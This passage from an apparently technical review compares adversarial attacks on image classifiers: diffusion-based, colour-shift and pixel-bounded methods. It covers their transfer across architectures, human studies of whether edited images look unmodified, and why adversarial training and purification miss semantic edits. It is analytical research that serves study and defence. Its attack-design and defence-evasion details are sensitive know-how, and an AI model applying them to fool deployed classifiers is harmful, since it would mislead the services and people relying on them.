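Given u^x and u^y, the program can recover z^y from the second equation and then z^x from the first, so it recalculates earlier states when needed instead of storing them. Another reversible step mixes the two copies slightly to keep them close.

IDATA also restricts the attack to low frequencies. It uses a Haar wavelet transform to split the noisy code into a coarse part, essentially the averages of 2 × 2 blocks of numbers, and a fine part, which holds the differences within each block. The attack can change only the coarse part, which contains a quarter of the numbers. It goes back 20 of 50 diffusion steps and penalises LPIPS, the measure of visible difference.

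A diffusion attack may not need an explicit constraint to produce broad changes. The method in *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) optimises the code of Stable Diffusion's autoencoder under a soft pixel limit. Its changes are also mostly low-frequency, which the paper attributes to the decoder.

### One surrogate, ten unseen networks

Pan and colleagues compared nine attacks on the 1,000 images of the ImageNet-compatible dataset, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The second column gives their average error over ten unseen networks. The next two columns give averages of the listed results for three older convolutional networks (VGG-19, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3) and for four vision transformers.

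| Attack | All ten | Older convolutional networks | Transformers | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean error) | 10.6% | 15% | 5% | – |
| IDATA | 62.7% | 77% | 55% | 0.133 |
| DiffAttack | 60.9% | 74% | 53% | 0.137 |
| DiffAdvMAP | 60.9% | 76% | 52% | 0.136 |
| ACA | 60.5% | 70% | 55% | 0.378 |
| VENOM | 55.6% | 41% | 66% | 0.169 |
| PI-FGSM (bounded) | 48.7% | 76% | 32% | 0.136 |
| cAdv | 40.9% | 51% | 33% | 0.156 |
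| DI-FGSM (bounded) | 40.5% | 72% | 20% | 0.143 |
| ReColorAdv | 39.4% | 56% | 30% | 0.154 |

The 10.6% is the mean over all eleven networks, including ResNet-50; the mean over the ten unseen networks is 11.0%. Corrected for clean error as in the first section, IDATA's average corresponds to a success rate of at least about 58% on correctly labelled images.

The four leading attacks are within 2.2 points of each other. IDATA also comes first with the other three surrogates that Pan and colleagues tried, but never by more than 1.8 points. Its advantage over ACA is clearer in LPIPS (lower is better), where ACA's score is almost three times as high. The next section covers human studies of whether ACA's images keep their content.

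The diffusion attacks' advantage in this comparison comes mostly from fooling architectures unlike the surrogate, as the low-frequency explanation predicts. On the older convolutional networks, PI-FGSM, a bounded attack from 2020, caused almost as many errors as IDATA and more than ACA. On the transformers and ConvNeXt, the diffusion attacks were far ahead, with IDATA reaching 62.2% and PI-FGSM 27.5%. VENOM's images, made on a convolutional network, fooled transformers more often than they fooled the convolutional networks most like the surrogate. This would not be expected from either shared features or aligned gradients, and Pan and colleagues do not explain it.

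These results are all for untargeted attacks. When Jianqi Chen and colleagues required one particular wrong label, DiffAttack and the attacks they compared it with all transferred poorly. Liu and colleagues had found the same with pixel noise.

### How much depends on the pair of networks

The choice of surrogate changes IDATA's results far more than the choice between diffusion attacks does. The table gives IDATA's average error for each type of target, calculated from the entries Pan and colleagues list, excluding the surrogate. The older convolutional networks now include ResNet-50 when it is a target, and the mixers are Mixer-B/16 and Mixer-L/16.

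| Surrogate | Older convolutional networks | ConvNeXt | Transformers | Mixers | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77% | 62% | 55% | 57% | 62.7% |
| Inception-v3 | 46% | 26% | 30% | 46% | 37.6% |
| Swin-B (transformer) | 63% | 60% | 66% | 69% | 65.0% |
| Mixer-B/16 | 55% | 44% | 54% | 86% | 56.6% |

Images transfer better between similar architectures. Those made on Mixer-B/16 raised the error of the larger Mixer-L/16 to 85.5%, but that of ConvNeXt only to 43.7%. The direction of transfer also matters. Images made on ResNet-50 fooled Inception-v3 71.3% of the time, whereas images made on Inception-v3 fooled ResNet-50 only 42.6% of the time. Inception-v3's higher clean error (19.5%, compared with 7.3% for ResNet-50) explains only part of this 29-point gap. Images made on Swin-B transferred most evenly, with error rates between 60.0% and 69.6% on every target.

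The 37.6% for Inception-v3 differs from the 43.0% that Pan and colleagues report in a column meant to exclude the surrogate. The ten entries for unseen networks sum to 376.0, an average of 37.6%. Adding IDATA's 97.2% on Inception-v3 itself and dividing by eleven gives 43.0%, so the published average includes the surrogate.

The same mistake affects all nine attacks in that part of the table. Corrected the same way, ACA falls from 41.8% to 36.7%, DiffAdvMAP from 42.1% to 36.4%, VENOM from 41.9% to 36.1% and DiffAttack from 39.3% to 34.6%. The corrected DiffAttack figure is consistent with the average accuracy of 65.4% that Jianqi Chen and colleagues reported for the attack with this surrogate. IDATA remains first, and ACA moves from fourth to second. The averages for the other three surrogates are correct.

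The correction matters most for the claim that diffusion attacks transfer well regardless of the surrogate. From Inception-v3, IDATA fooled the four transformers only about 30% of the time. *TRAIL* (2025), which proposes another diffusion attack, similarly argues that the changes made by ACA and DiffAttack still depend heavily on the surrogate, which limits how well they work on other networks.

Inception-v3 may be a poor surrogate in these experiments partly because Jianqi Chen et al. and Pan et al. shrink the images from 299 to 224 pixels on each side. At that size it mislabels 19.5% of the clean images, compared with 4.8% in the tests by Jiang et al. Different trained versions of the network could also explain the discrepancy. Either way, the targets can differ considerably between papers that use the same 1,000 images and nominally the same network.

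### Birds and cars

Pan and colleagues repeated the comparison on CUB-200-2011, which contains bird photographs sorted by species, and Stanford Cars, which contains car photographs sorted by model. They used three convolutional networks, each in turn as the surrogate for the other two. These tests did not include ACA. The table gives the average error on the two unseen networks.

| Attack | Birds: ResNet-50 | Birds: SENet154 | Birds: SE-ResNet101 | Cars: ResNet-50 | Cars: SENet154 | Cars: SE-ResNet101 |
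|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDATA | 84.0% | 69.9% | 83.7% | 86.3% | 71.5% | 85.8% |
| DiffAdvMAP | 82.9% | 67.7% | 83.3% | 84.9% | 68.3% | 84.9% |
| DiffAttack | 82.0% | 47.5% | 74.8% | 85.9% | 65.1% | 83.3% |
| VENOM | 68.6% | 69.0% | 68.4% | 70.7% | 60.2% | 70.7% |
| PI-FGSM | 69.3% | 41.9% | 74.3% | 72.7% | 46.4% | 76.1% |
| cAdv | 61.9% | 68.9% | 66.6% | 37.2% | 38.3% | 37.5% |

IDATA comes first in all six columns, although its lead over the runner-up is as small as 0.4 points. The errors are much higher than on ImageNet, partly because the networks already mislabel 22.4% of the clean birds and 25.1% of the clean cars on average. But IDATA's success rate on correctly labelled images is also higher. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, and assuming every clean error persists under attack, it is about 80% for birds and 82% for cars, compared with 58% for the ImageNet-compatible images.

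Closely related classes probably make the attack easier, since a small change may be enough to switch the network's prediction from one species or car model to another. But small details such as a wing bar can also define a species, so an edit that redraws feathers could change the correct label. Low LPIPS scores do not rule this out, and the experiment did not include a check by bird experts.

The three networks are also more alike than those in the main comparison. Two share a design that reweights internal features, and none is a transformer. The results therefore extend the evidence to new kinds of pictures but do not test transfer between distant architectures. They again depended heavily on the surrogate. With DiffAttack, the error rate on birds was 82.0% for images made on ResNet-50 and 47.5% for those made on SENet154.

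### Does restricting the attack to low frequencies help?

Pan and colleagues tested IDATA's low-frequency constraint and the reversible steps separately and together. In this ablation, the constraint reduced transfer, although Pan and colleagues credit it with an improvement.

| Reversible steps | Low-frequency constraint | Average success | LPIPS | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 67.1% | 0.162 | 37.9 GB |
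| No | Yes | 64.4% | 0.143 | 37.9 GB |
| Yes | No | 67.3% | 0.159 | 13.1 GB |
| Yes | Yes | 65.0% | 0.138 | 13.1 GB |

Adding the constraint lowered success by 2.7 points without the reversible steps and by 2.3 points with them, but it also reduced visible change, from 0.162 to 0.143 and from 0.159 to 0.138 respectively. As intended, the reversible steps cut memory use by about two-thirds and hardly affected success.

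Pan and colleagues could reasonably reply that the comparison should hold visible change constant. An attacker without the constraint would have to make smaller changes to bring LPIPS down from 0.159 to 0.138, and success might then fall below 65.0%. If it did, the constraint would improve transfer for a given visible change. They apply the same principle when they compare different amounts of noising, allowing an LPIPS of at most 0.14, but the ablation does not include a version without the constraint at that level. They also varied the step size and the weight of the LPIPS penalty in IDATA, and found that larger steps raised both success and LPIPS. Repeating that test without the constraint would show which version transfers better at equal LPIPS.

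The attack kept about 96% of its success when it could change only the coarse part of the code, a quarter of the numbers. Most of its effect on unseen networks can therefore come from coarse changes, which is compatible with the low-frequency explanation of transfer. But the program optimises δ afresh within whatever part of the code it may use, so an attack restricted to the fine part might also do well. Pan and colleagues compared coarse, fine and unrestricted changes only for their appearance, where coarse changes scored much better. The ablation also averages over all targets, so it can't test the prediction that coarse changes lose less of their effect when the architecture changes. That would require separate results for similar and dissimilar targets.

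Noising the image for more steps generally raised the attack's success, and the reversible steps kept memory use manageable. But noising for 24 of the 50 steps already exceeded the LPIPS limit of 0.14 on visible change, so Pan and colleagues stopped at 20.

### What APA gains over ACA

Jiang and colleagues tested APA with four surrogates and ten networks, only some of which appear in the study by Pan and colleagues. Averaged over the surrogates, APA-SG beat ACA by 12.5 percentage points and Natural Color Fool by 30.2. APA-GC beat the same two attacks by 24.4 and 42.2 points. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the average error on unseen networks was 88.0% for APA-GC, 75.3% for APA-SG, 59.5% for ACA and 41.9% for Natural Color Fool. On clean images, the ten networks had a mean error of 6.8%.

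Comparing ACA with APA-SG is fairer than comparing it with APA-GC, because ACA and APA-SG both use the skip gradient. APA-SG did not always beat ACA. With three of the four surrogates, its images fooled Swin-B less often than ACA's did. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, for example, the rates were 45.7% for APA-SG and 51.9% for ACA. APA-GC's images fooled Swin-B more often than ACA's with every surrogate.

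An ablation with ResNet-50 as the surrogate shows where the gains come from.

| Version of APA | Error on ResNet-50 | Average error on unseen networks |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting the noisy code only | 96.8% | 48.3% |
| With guidance at each denoising step | 99.7% | 54.9% |
| With averaging over altered images | 92.1% | 62.4% |
| With both (APA-SG) | 99.6% | 75.3% |
| With both and the full gradient (APA-GC) | 99.7% | 88.0% |
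| Full gradient, changing the caption instead of the code | 99.5% | 62.1% |

The third row supports the overfitting explanation. Averaging the gradient over altered copies lowered the attack's success by 4.7 points on the surrogate, ResNet-50, but raised it by 14.1 points on unseen networks. An attacker who chose between versions by their success on the surrogate would have rejected the one that transferred better.

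Jiang and colleagues attribute APA-GC's improvement over APA-SG to its more accurate gradient. But APA-SG uses 50 denoising steps and APA-GC uses ten, so the gradient may not explain all of the improvement. Using more than ten steps in APA-GC reduced its success, which they explain by the bias that builds up when a gradient passes through a very long chain.

The last row concerns semantic edits more directly, because a caption describes content that people can name. Changing the caption's numerical form was much less effective than changing the code. Jianqi Chen and colleagues also found that changes to the caption transferred weakly, and *SCA* rejects them because the caption helps to preserve the picture's meaning. But the caption version of APA changed the images less, with an LPIPS of 0.09 compared with 0.23 for APA-GC, which may explain part of its disadvantage.

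APA-GC also scored better than ACA on LPIPS, where ACA had 0.37, so its advantage over ACA did not come from distorting the pictures more. Its advantage over IDATA probably did. Pan and colleagues leave APA out of their comparison, but the 2026 query-attack study described above included it, with the same clean accuracy and FID as in the study by Jianqi Chen and colleagues. APA-GC's average error in the 2026 study was 82.3%, well above IDATA's averages, which range from 37.6% to 65.0% across its four surrogates. Its FID was also higher, at 72.0 compared with 60 to 64 for IDATA. Although the surrogates differ, APA-GC appears to transfer better than IDATA but to alter the images more visibly.

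### Comparison with the strongest bounded attacks

Pan and colleagues tested two bounded attacks, DI-FGSM from 2019 and PI-FGSM from 2020, so their comparison, like the earlier ones with colour attacks, leaves out the strongest bounded attacks. Jianqi Chen and colleagues, who used the same targets and images, included a stronger one from 2022, S²I-FGSM, which randomly varies the image's frequencies while computing the gradient. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, S²I-FGSM caused an average error of 59.1% on unseen networks, and DiffAttack caused 60.8%. With ConvNeXt, S²I-FGSM caused 79.5% and DiffAttack 77.8%. DiffAttack beat the best bounded attack with four of the six surrogates.

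The two studies' results for PI-FGSM also differ. Jianqi Chen and colleagues report errors on VGG-19 and MobileNet-v2 that are 10 to 35 points higher than Pan and colleagues list for the same surrogates. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the PI-FGSM errors reported by Jianqi Chen and colleagues average 41.6% over unseen networks, compared with IDATA's corrected 37.6%. An attack from 2020 may therefore outperform the newest diffusion attack when Inception-v3 is the surrogate.

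For current bounded attacks, the best source is the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, which also runs DiffAttack. It uses the ImageNet-compatible images, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, and limits changes to 16 units per pixel value. Averaging its results over the seven unseen, undefended networks gives 45.2% for DiffAttack, 38.7% for PI-FGSM and 50.9% for DIM, a version of DI-FGSM with momentum. The benchmark's version of the 2022 frequency-based attack, also with momentum, reached 75.6%. Of two newer attacks, MEF, which looks for broad regions of high loss, reached 86.7%, and OPS, which accumulates gradients over many random transformations and small perturbations of the image, reached 96.5%.

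The next table shows these results alongside those from the studies that introduced IDATA and APA. It covers four networks or network families that all three studies include, always with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

| Attack and source of the result | MobileNet-v2 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PI-FGSM, IDATA study | 75.0% | 76.0% | 34.7% | 22.5% |
| PI-FGSM, benchmark | 59.2% | 57.9% | 16.3% | 20.6% |
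| DiffAttack, IDATA study | 77.1% | 69.0% | 51.2% | 56.2% |
| DiffAttack, benchmark | 51.3% | 47.1% | 30.7% | 47.1% |
| APA-GC, APA study | 97.6% | 93.5% | 75.6% | 63.8% |
| MEF, benchmark | 94.1% | 91.4% | 68.4% | 88.3% |
| OPS, benchmark | 98.6% | 98.7% | 90.6% | 96.3% |

PI-FGSM and DiffAttack both did worse in the benchmark, often by 15 to 25 points, so its targets seem harder to fool. This could be because the benchmark used different trained versions of the same architectures. Wang and colleagues recommend recent versions of the ResNet family because stronger data augmentation has made them more robust. They also recommend saving attacked images as ordinary files before testing, which rounds the pixel values and can weaken an attack. If the benchmark's targets are harder to fool, the results for MEF and OPS understate their lead over DiffAttack in the earlier study. That lead extends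 to transformers, where the older bounded attacks were weakest.

APA-GC is the only diffusion attack here whose results can be compared with those of MEF and OPS. It did slightly better than MEF on three of the four networks and worse than OPS on all four, with the largest gap on Swin. Its figures come from its own developers, who used different trained networks, so a difference of a few points means little.

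Visible change is the larger obstacle to a fair comparison. The benchmark's tables do not measure it, and noise of 16 units per pixel value is often easy to see. In the tests by Jianqi Chen and colleagues, S²I-FGSM had an FID of 79.8 and DiffAttack one of 62.6, although their success rates were almost equal. Diffusion attacks might well outperform MEF and OPS at the same visible distortion, but none of these studies makes that comparison. The attacks also differ in the computation they require. Many recent bounded attacks become stronger by computing gradients on numerous altered copies of each image, while diffusion attacks must run a large generative model.

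The evidence does not show that unrestricted attacks succeed more often than the best bounded ones, and OPS has the highest success rates. Wang and colleagues warn against comparing attacks across categories, because an attacker can combine them. Jiang and colleagues, for example, made APA stronger by adding image transformations developed for bounded attacks. Some of the success of newer diffusion attacks may therefore come from techniques that work equally well on pixel noise.

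## Human studies of whether the edited images pass as unmodified

The comparisons of diffusion attacks above used LPIPS and FID as proxies for human judgment. A few research groups have asked people directly. The most rigorous study covered six attacks and found that, on average, participants could tell each attack's images from real photographs. Researchers have much less often asked the separate question of whether the images still show the same object.

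### How Fazlija and colleagues ran their study

Fazlija and colleagues collected ratings from 346 people in six experiments, one for each attack. Each participant saw 50 real photographs and 50 successful adversarial images, mixed together and shown one at a time. Participants rated each image from −2 (definitely modified) through 0 (unsure) to +2 (definitely real). Because the images were drawn at random, participants usually judged an adversarial image without seeing its original.

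Because many of the attacks change colours, participants first took a short colour blindness test. They then had to find the modified picture in at least five of six pairs. The main task included six extra images to check that they were paying attention.

Fazlija and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 that had undergone adversarial training against changes of up to 4 units per pixel value. They took photographs from ImageNet's validation set and discarded those with more than one ImageNet object. From the rest, they chose the ones that the network classified correctly with the most confidence, then removed any with watermarks, filters or other signs of editing, which left 2,966 images.

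Other features of the design made edits easier to notice. Participants saw the study title "How good are you at detecting modified images?" and instructions that listed filters, recolouring, noise and unusually sharp edges as signs of modification. They could also earn a place on a leaderboard by answering correctly. A guard watching a camera for anything strange might be about as alert, but someone scrolling through pictures would probably notice less.

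### Why a non-significant difference is not enough

Under the third condition in Fazlija and colleagues' definition, an attack passes if the average ratings of real and attacked images differ by no more than 0.2. An ordinary significance test cannot establish this, because it can only provide evidence that a difference exists, and a small study can easily fail to find that evidence. For example, if a few people rate real images 0.5 points higher than attacked ones, with a standard error of 0.4, the difference is not significant, but the data are compatible with a true difference anywhere from about −0.3 to 1.3.

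Fazlija and colleagues therefore use an equivalence test, which puts the burden of proof on the attack. If D is the average rating of real images minus that of attacked images, the data must reject two hypotheses:

D < −0.2 and D > 0.2

The two sets of images count as equivalent only if the data reject both null hypotheses at the 5% level. A small study with noisy ratings will usually not meet this standard, so an attack no longer passes just because the study was too weak to detect a difference.

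The margin of 0.2 comes from the first three experiments. Fazlija and colleagues drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants and measured how much the average rating of real images varied between groups. In the experiment on the hue-and-saturation shift, group averages ranged from 0.75 to 1.11, at most 0.19 from the overall average of 0.92. The margin therefore reflects how much ratings fluctuate by chance, not how large a difference an attacker could tolerate.

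### The six attacks

Five of the attacks appeared in earlier sections. The sixth, AdvPP, is a 2024 diffusion attack by Zhang, Zhang and Wischik that samples images likely to both mislead the classifier and keep the original's content. The attacks had access to the target classifier, so the success rates below are not transfer rates. The target had labelled every original correctly, so errors on unmodified images do not inflate the rates.

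| Attack | Success rate | Rating of attacked images | Rating of real images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue-and-saturation shift | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

No attack passed the equivalence test. Even AdvPP's difference is more than five times the margin, so a somewhat different margin would not have changed the outcome. Failing an equivalence test does not by itself prove that two averages differ, but the p-value for the hypothesis D > 0.2 was 1.000 for every attack, so a test in the opposite direction would almost certainly have found a difference above 0.2.

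*Natural Color Fool* describes unrestricted attacks as able to yield "human-imperceptible adversarial examples", yet its own attack received the lowest average rating of the six attacks tested. The simple hue-and-saturation shift from 2018 did better than all the newer attacks except ACA, whose images came slightly closer to the real photographs.

That second comparison is needed because people judge each image partly against the others they see. In the AdvPP and ACA experiments, participants trusted real photographs less and spent more than eight seconds on each image, compared with six or seven in the other experiments. They apparently became more suspicious of all the images because the edits were harder to spot.

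Fazlija and colleagues' figures for six attacks suggest a trade-off between how often an attack succeeds and how natural its images look. Attacks with higher success rates tended to get lower human ratings (rank correlation −0.83), and the two most convincing attacks succeeded least often. The researchers conclude instead that success rate and naturalness are not correlated, and six attacks are too few to be sure of a trade-off.

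The equivalence test also concerns averages, but an attacker who can choose the most convincing of the finished images to submit does not need the average image to pass.

### Earlier studies with more favourable results

Bhattad and colleagues tested their own colour attack, cAdv, on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site. Workers saw an attacked and an unmodified picture together for three seconds and chose the realistic one. A score of 0.5 would mean they chose the attacked picture half the time. Across 598 workers, versions of cAdv scored between 0.427 and 0.476, and those that could change colours more freely scored lower. The texture attack scored between 0.406 and 0.433. Bhattad and colleagues took this to mean workers had difficulty telling the pictures apart.

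The design probably made the edits harder to detect. For each attack, 200 attacked images and their originals were combined into 600 different pairs, so many pairs apparently showed two different photographs. The subject also strongly influenced which picture workers chose. Even for a bounded pixel attack with faint noise, they chose the attacked picture 75% of the time when it showed a merganser, a kind of duck, and 27% of the time when it showed a photocopier. If workers often chose by subject, the overall score would move towards 0.5 however visible the edits were.

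Qiu and colleagues ran a similar test on faces with edited attributes. Across 2,620 answers, 77 participants chose the adversarial image as more reasonable-looking 39.1% of the time, compared with 30.3% for a pixel attack. Participants clearly favoured the originals, since guessing would give 50% and the reported margin of error is about two points, although Qiu and colleagues describe 39.1% as close to 50%. Neither study tested for equivalence or asked people what the pictures showed.

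### Whether the robust target forced stronger edits

The results for cAdv are hard to reconcile. Fazlija and colleagues used nearly the same settings as a version that scored 0.473 in Bhattad and colleagues' study, yet their participants gave its images an average rating of −1.67. The studies differed in the question asked, the viewing time, the pairing of images and the target model. Bhattad and colleagues attacked an ordinary ResNet-50, whereas Fazlija and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained network, which they acknowledge may require more obtrusive changes. They also suggest that earlier papers may have chosen their example images strategically.

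A classifier that is hard to fool should most affect attacks that continue until they succeed. The hue-and-saturation shift and cAdv both do this, so they should alter images more heavily against such a classifier.

Natural Color Fool, by contrast, always runs its full search, and ACA always takes ten steps within a fixed limit on the latent code. Their images would probably look about as heavily edited against a weaker target. Participants rated only images that had fooled the target, which could favour stronger edits. But this selection can hardly explain Natural Color Fool's rating, because that attack succeeded on 92.2% of the photographs.

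Collecting ratings for images made against an ordinary network would settle the question. Fazlija and colleagues estimate that repeating the study with another target would cost about $1,750 in participant payments, plus computing time. Instead, they tested whether the existing images fooled other classifiers.

### Transfer to four standard classifiers

The attacks in this test used the robust ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The targets were a standard ResNet-50 and three vision transformers, ViT-B/16, Swin-L and DeiT-B, none of which the attacks had used. Fazlija and colleagues counted how many of the four targets each image fooled, a measure they call transfer breadth. The first three columns below cover the images that people had rated, and the last two give error rates on the attacked images. The networks misclassified only about 1% of the original photographs.

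| Attack | Fooled none | Fooled one to three | Fooled all four | Error, ResNet-50 | Average error, transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue-and-saturation shift | 92.4% | 6.1% | 1.4% | 4.7% | 5.2% |
| cAdv | 63.9% | 30.9% | 5.2% | 25.5% | 15.1% |
| Natural Color Fool | 60.7% | 35.4% | 3.9% | 34.4% | 10.8% |
| DiffAttack | 42.4% | 40.5% | 17.2% | 47.4% | 31.6% |
| AdvPP | 75.9% | 21.6% | 2.5% | 14.5% | 10.5% |
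| ACA | 17.0% | 30.0% | 52.9% | 73.4% | 66.2% |

All these images had already fooled the surrogate, and some attacks produced far more of them than others. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of original photographs for which an attack produced an image that fooled both the surrogate and the target model. With the standard ResNet-50 as the target, this share is about 31% for ACA (42.8% × 73.4%) and about 32% for Natural Color Fool. ACA is still well ahead on the transformers, averaging 28% compared with 10% for Natural Color Fool.

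The hue-and-saturation shift transferred much worse here than in the earlier colour experiments, where images made on ResNet-18 raised ResNet-50's error to 37.0%. One possible reason is that adversarial training makes a network rely on different cues, so an edit chosen to fool it doesn't change the cues an ordinary network uses. Another is that these photographs are unusually easy to classify. The experiment changed both the training and the photographs, so it cannot separate their effects.

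The number of classifiers an image fooled had almost no correlation with its human ratings, with rank correlations ranging from −0.16 for DiffAttack to 0.08 for cAdv. Fazlija and colleagues infer that fooling people and fooling several classifiers are largely separate goals, and that the low ratings are not specific to the classifier they targeted.

Neither conclusion is secure. ACA's 1,099 rated images received 2,500 ratings, a little over two each, and averages of so few ratings would be noisy enough to hide a moderate correlation. AdvPP and the hue-and-saturation shift had around nine or ten ratings per image, but most of their images fooled no other network, which left little variation in breadth to correlate with the ratings. The test also reused images made to fool the robust network, so it cannot show how an attack's images would look if they had needed to fool only an ordinary one.

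Fazlija and colleagues ran a seventh experiment, with 50 more participants, on GA-DMI-FSA, an attack by Liu, Zhang and Zhang that relied entirely on transfer. It is the unrestricted variant of a method that won a 2021 competition for attacks on ImageNet classifiers. The attack crafts images on several surrogates and uses a separate set of networks to decide when the change is large enough. Only 108 of the 2,966 photographs, or 3.6%, yielded an image that fooled the robust ResNet-50. Those images had an average rating of −0.52, the same as AdvPP's, while real photographs in the experiment averaged 0.49. This attack also failed the equivalence test.

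### ACA's transfer and lost content

Fazlija and colleagues observe that ACA effectively produces new images that "only vaguely resemble" the originals and usually show the main object in an abstract form. This casts doubt on how well the attack transfers, because the scoring program counts an image as a success even if its correct label has changed. If 30% of ACA's images no longer showed the original object, for example, they could account for more than half of the 52.9% that fooled all four networks.

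The errors fit this explanation, since lost content should affect every architecture about equally. ACA's images misled the transformers almost as often as they misled ResNet-50, whereas Natural Color Fool's error rate was two-thirds lower on the transformers than on ResNet-50. However, under the low-frequency explanation, broad changes should also carry over between architectures, so these error rates don't show whether the classifiers have a real weakness or the edits ruined the pictures.

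The human ratings don't show which explanation is correct either. Participants usually did not see the original, so they could reasonably rate an image as real even if the object had turned into something else. ACA's relatively good rating is not evidence that its images kept their labels. Telling the two explanations apart would require having people label ACA's images and then recounting transfer using only the images with the correct label.

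### Automatic quality scores

Most papers on unrestricted attacks use automatic scores instead of human judgements. Fazlija and colleagues compared the two by calculating eight such scores for each attack and combining the rankings. Natural Color Fool, which people rated worst, came first with 31 of a possible 40 points. AdvPP, which people rated best, came fifth with 17, and ACA came last with 11.

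The Fréchet distance, the measure behind FID, gave a similar result when computed with features from a newer network than the one FID uses. Natural Color Fool had the best score, 147, and AdvPP had the worst, 1,865.

Some of this disagreement may come from how the Fréchet distance was calculated. Estimates from few images tend to be too high, and the calculation used every successful image, about 2,700 for Natural Color Fool and 241 for AdvPP. Ranking the attacks by number of images gives almost the same order as ranking them by distance, so some attacks may have scored better partly because they succeeded more often.

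Scores for individual images avoid that problem but did not do much better. Fazlija and colleagues tested 15 measures that compare each attacked image with its original, including LPIPS and SSIM. The best overall was TOPIQ, a neural network that estimates image quality. Its rank correlation with human ratings was 0.46 for the hue-and-saturation shift and 0.27 for DiffAttack, but between −0.06 and 0.14 for the other four attacks. The small number of ratings per image limits how high these correlations could be. The measures also calculate how far an image has moved from its original, whereas the participants usually had not seen the original.

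When two attacks have the same LPIPS or FID, people may find one much easier to spot, which weakens the comparisons of diffusion attacks in the previous section.

Fazlija and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to rate each picture, using nearly the same instructions they gave the participants. It gave real photographs an average of 1.81. Average ratings for attacked images were between −0.91 and −1.51 for four of the attacks, −0.63 for ACA and +0.50 for AdvPP. It rated only 29.5% of AdvPP's images as modified. Its ranking of the attacks matched the human ranking more closely than the combined automatic scores did. Rating a full set of images cost about $5, compared with £215 for a human study. Newer models may detect more or fewer of the edits.

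### Looking unmodified and keeping the label

Participants judged only whether an image had been modified. Their low ratings show that these attacks fail Fazlija and colleagues' third condition, natural appearance, but the study did not test the first, that people still give the image its original label. In one example from the study, Natural Color Fool gives a picture of a green lizard a prominent, unrealistic red colouring. Anyone would suspect editing, but most people could presumably still recognise the lizard. Recognisable content would be enough for the pirate streaming a boxing match, even if viewers noticed the editing.

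In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) asked people to label the adversarial images. Their attack uses a generative model to create a new image of a chosen class, such as a handwritten 3, rather than editing a photograph. It searches the latent code for a version that the classifier mislabels. Because there is no original image to take a label from, people had to judge which class each image belonged to. Five workers labelled each image, and the majority vote determined its label. Workers could also choose "N/A" if an image did not look legitimate or belonged to none of the classes. In a check on ordinary MNIST digits, the majority vote was correct 99.6% of the time.

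Song and colleagues made 1,000 images of each digit against each of two classifiers with mathematical guarantees against small pixel changes. Every image fooled its classifier, so the success rate would have been 100% if the intended labels were assumed correct. The workers who labeled the images agreed with the intended label for 86.6% of the images made against one classifier and 88.8% for the other. For the digit 1, they agreed on only 48.3% and 57.3%, so about half of the apparent successes on that digit were invalid.

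A second test measured appearance separately. Workers saw an adversarial image beside an ordinary one from the dataset and had to pick out the synthetic image. They were right 76.8% of the time for one classifier and 78.2% for the other, where guessing would give 50%. Most of the images thus kept their intended label even though people could often tell that they were artificial. (Bounded pixel attacks strong enough to reach similar success rates were easier to spot, at 92.9% and 87.6%.)

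Before measuring transfer, Song and colleagues also removed the images that workers had rejected. They then tested other classifiers on the remaining digits, which had been made against an adversarially trained network. An ordinary ResNet's error rose from 0.7% to 7.3%, and to 26.2% when the attack also added pixel noise. Across all five unseen classifiers, the error was between 4.9% and 22.9% without the noise and between 15.1% and 37.0% with it. These rates come from small networks and generated digits, so they are weak evidence about edited photographs. But because people had confirmed the labels first, lost content cannot explain these errors, though it might explain part of ACA's much higher rates.

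## Tests on defended classifiers and commercial services

Most of the classifiers tested above were undefended. A company that expects attacks can train its classifier on adversarial images or clean each picture before classifying it, and its service may also return labels that the attacker did not anticipate. Semantic edits survive older defences much better than pixel noise does. There is less evidence on recent defences. Only one of the three tests on commercial services described here used semantic edits.

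### Why a defence against noise may miss a change of colour

Adversarial training looks for the network parameters θ that

minimise E[max over δ in Δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y)]

Here L is the network's error and Δ is the set of changes it trains against. For each training image, an attack searches Δ for the most harmful change, and training then adjusts θ so that the network labels the result correctly. Δ usually lets each pixel value change by only a few units. With a limit of 4, the most distant image in Δ is about 1,550 units from a 224 × 224 original, compared with about 27,400 for the half-repainted picture in the section on theories. The training does not cover images that far away. A change of pose also falls outside Δ, because turning a bus by 10° swaps light and dark pixels along its edges.

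This training could even make a network depend more on colour, because faint noise destroys many finer patterns but not cues such as a lemon's yellow. That would fit Natural Color Fool's 92.2% success rate against the robust ResNet-50 in the human study by Fazlija and colleagues. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) report that AutoAttack, a standard set of white-box pixel attacks, succeeded on only 43.8% of images against a similar network when limited to 4 units. The two tests used different photographs, but the gap is large.

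Purification has a different weakness because it can leave natural-looking changes in place. DiffPure, a 2022 method, adds random noise to the picture and then removes it with a diffusion model. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 50 units. At any one pixel, it hides an adversarial change of 4 units. But averaged over a patch of 100 × 100 pixels, the noise shrinks to about half a unit, so a white wall turned green by a change of 100 units still looks green. The diffusion model restores whatever looks natural, and a green wall looks as natural as a white one. Adversarial noise also forms a pattern across many pixels, but that pattern doesn't look like anything in ordinary photographs, so the model tends to remove it along with the random noise.

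### Diffusion attacks on adversarially trained networks

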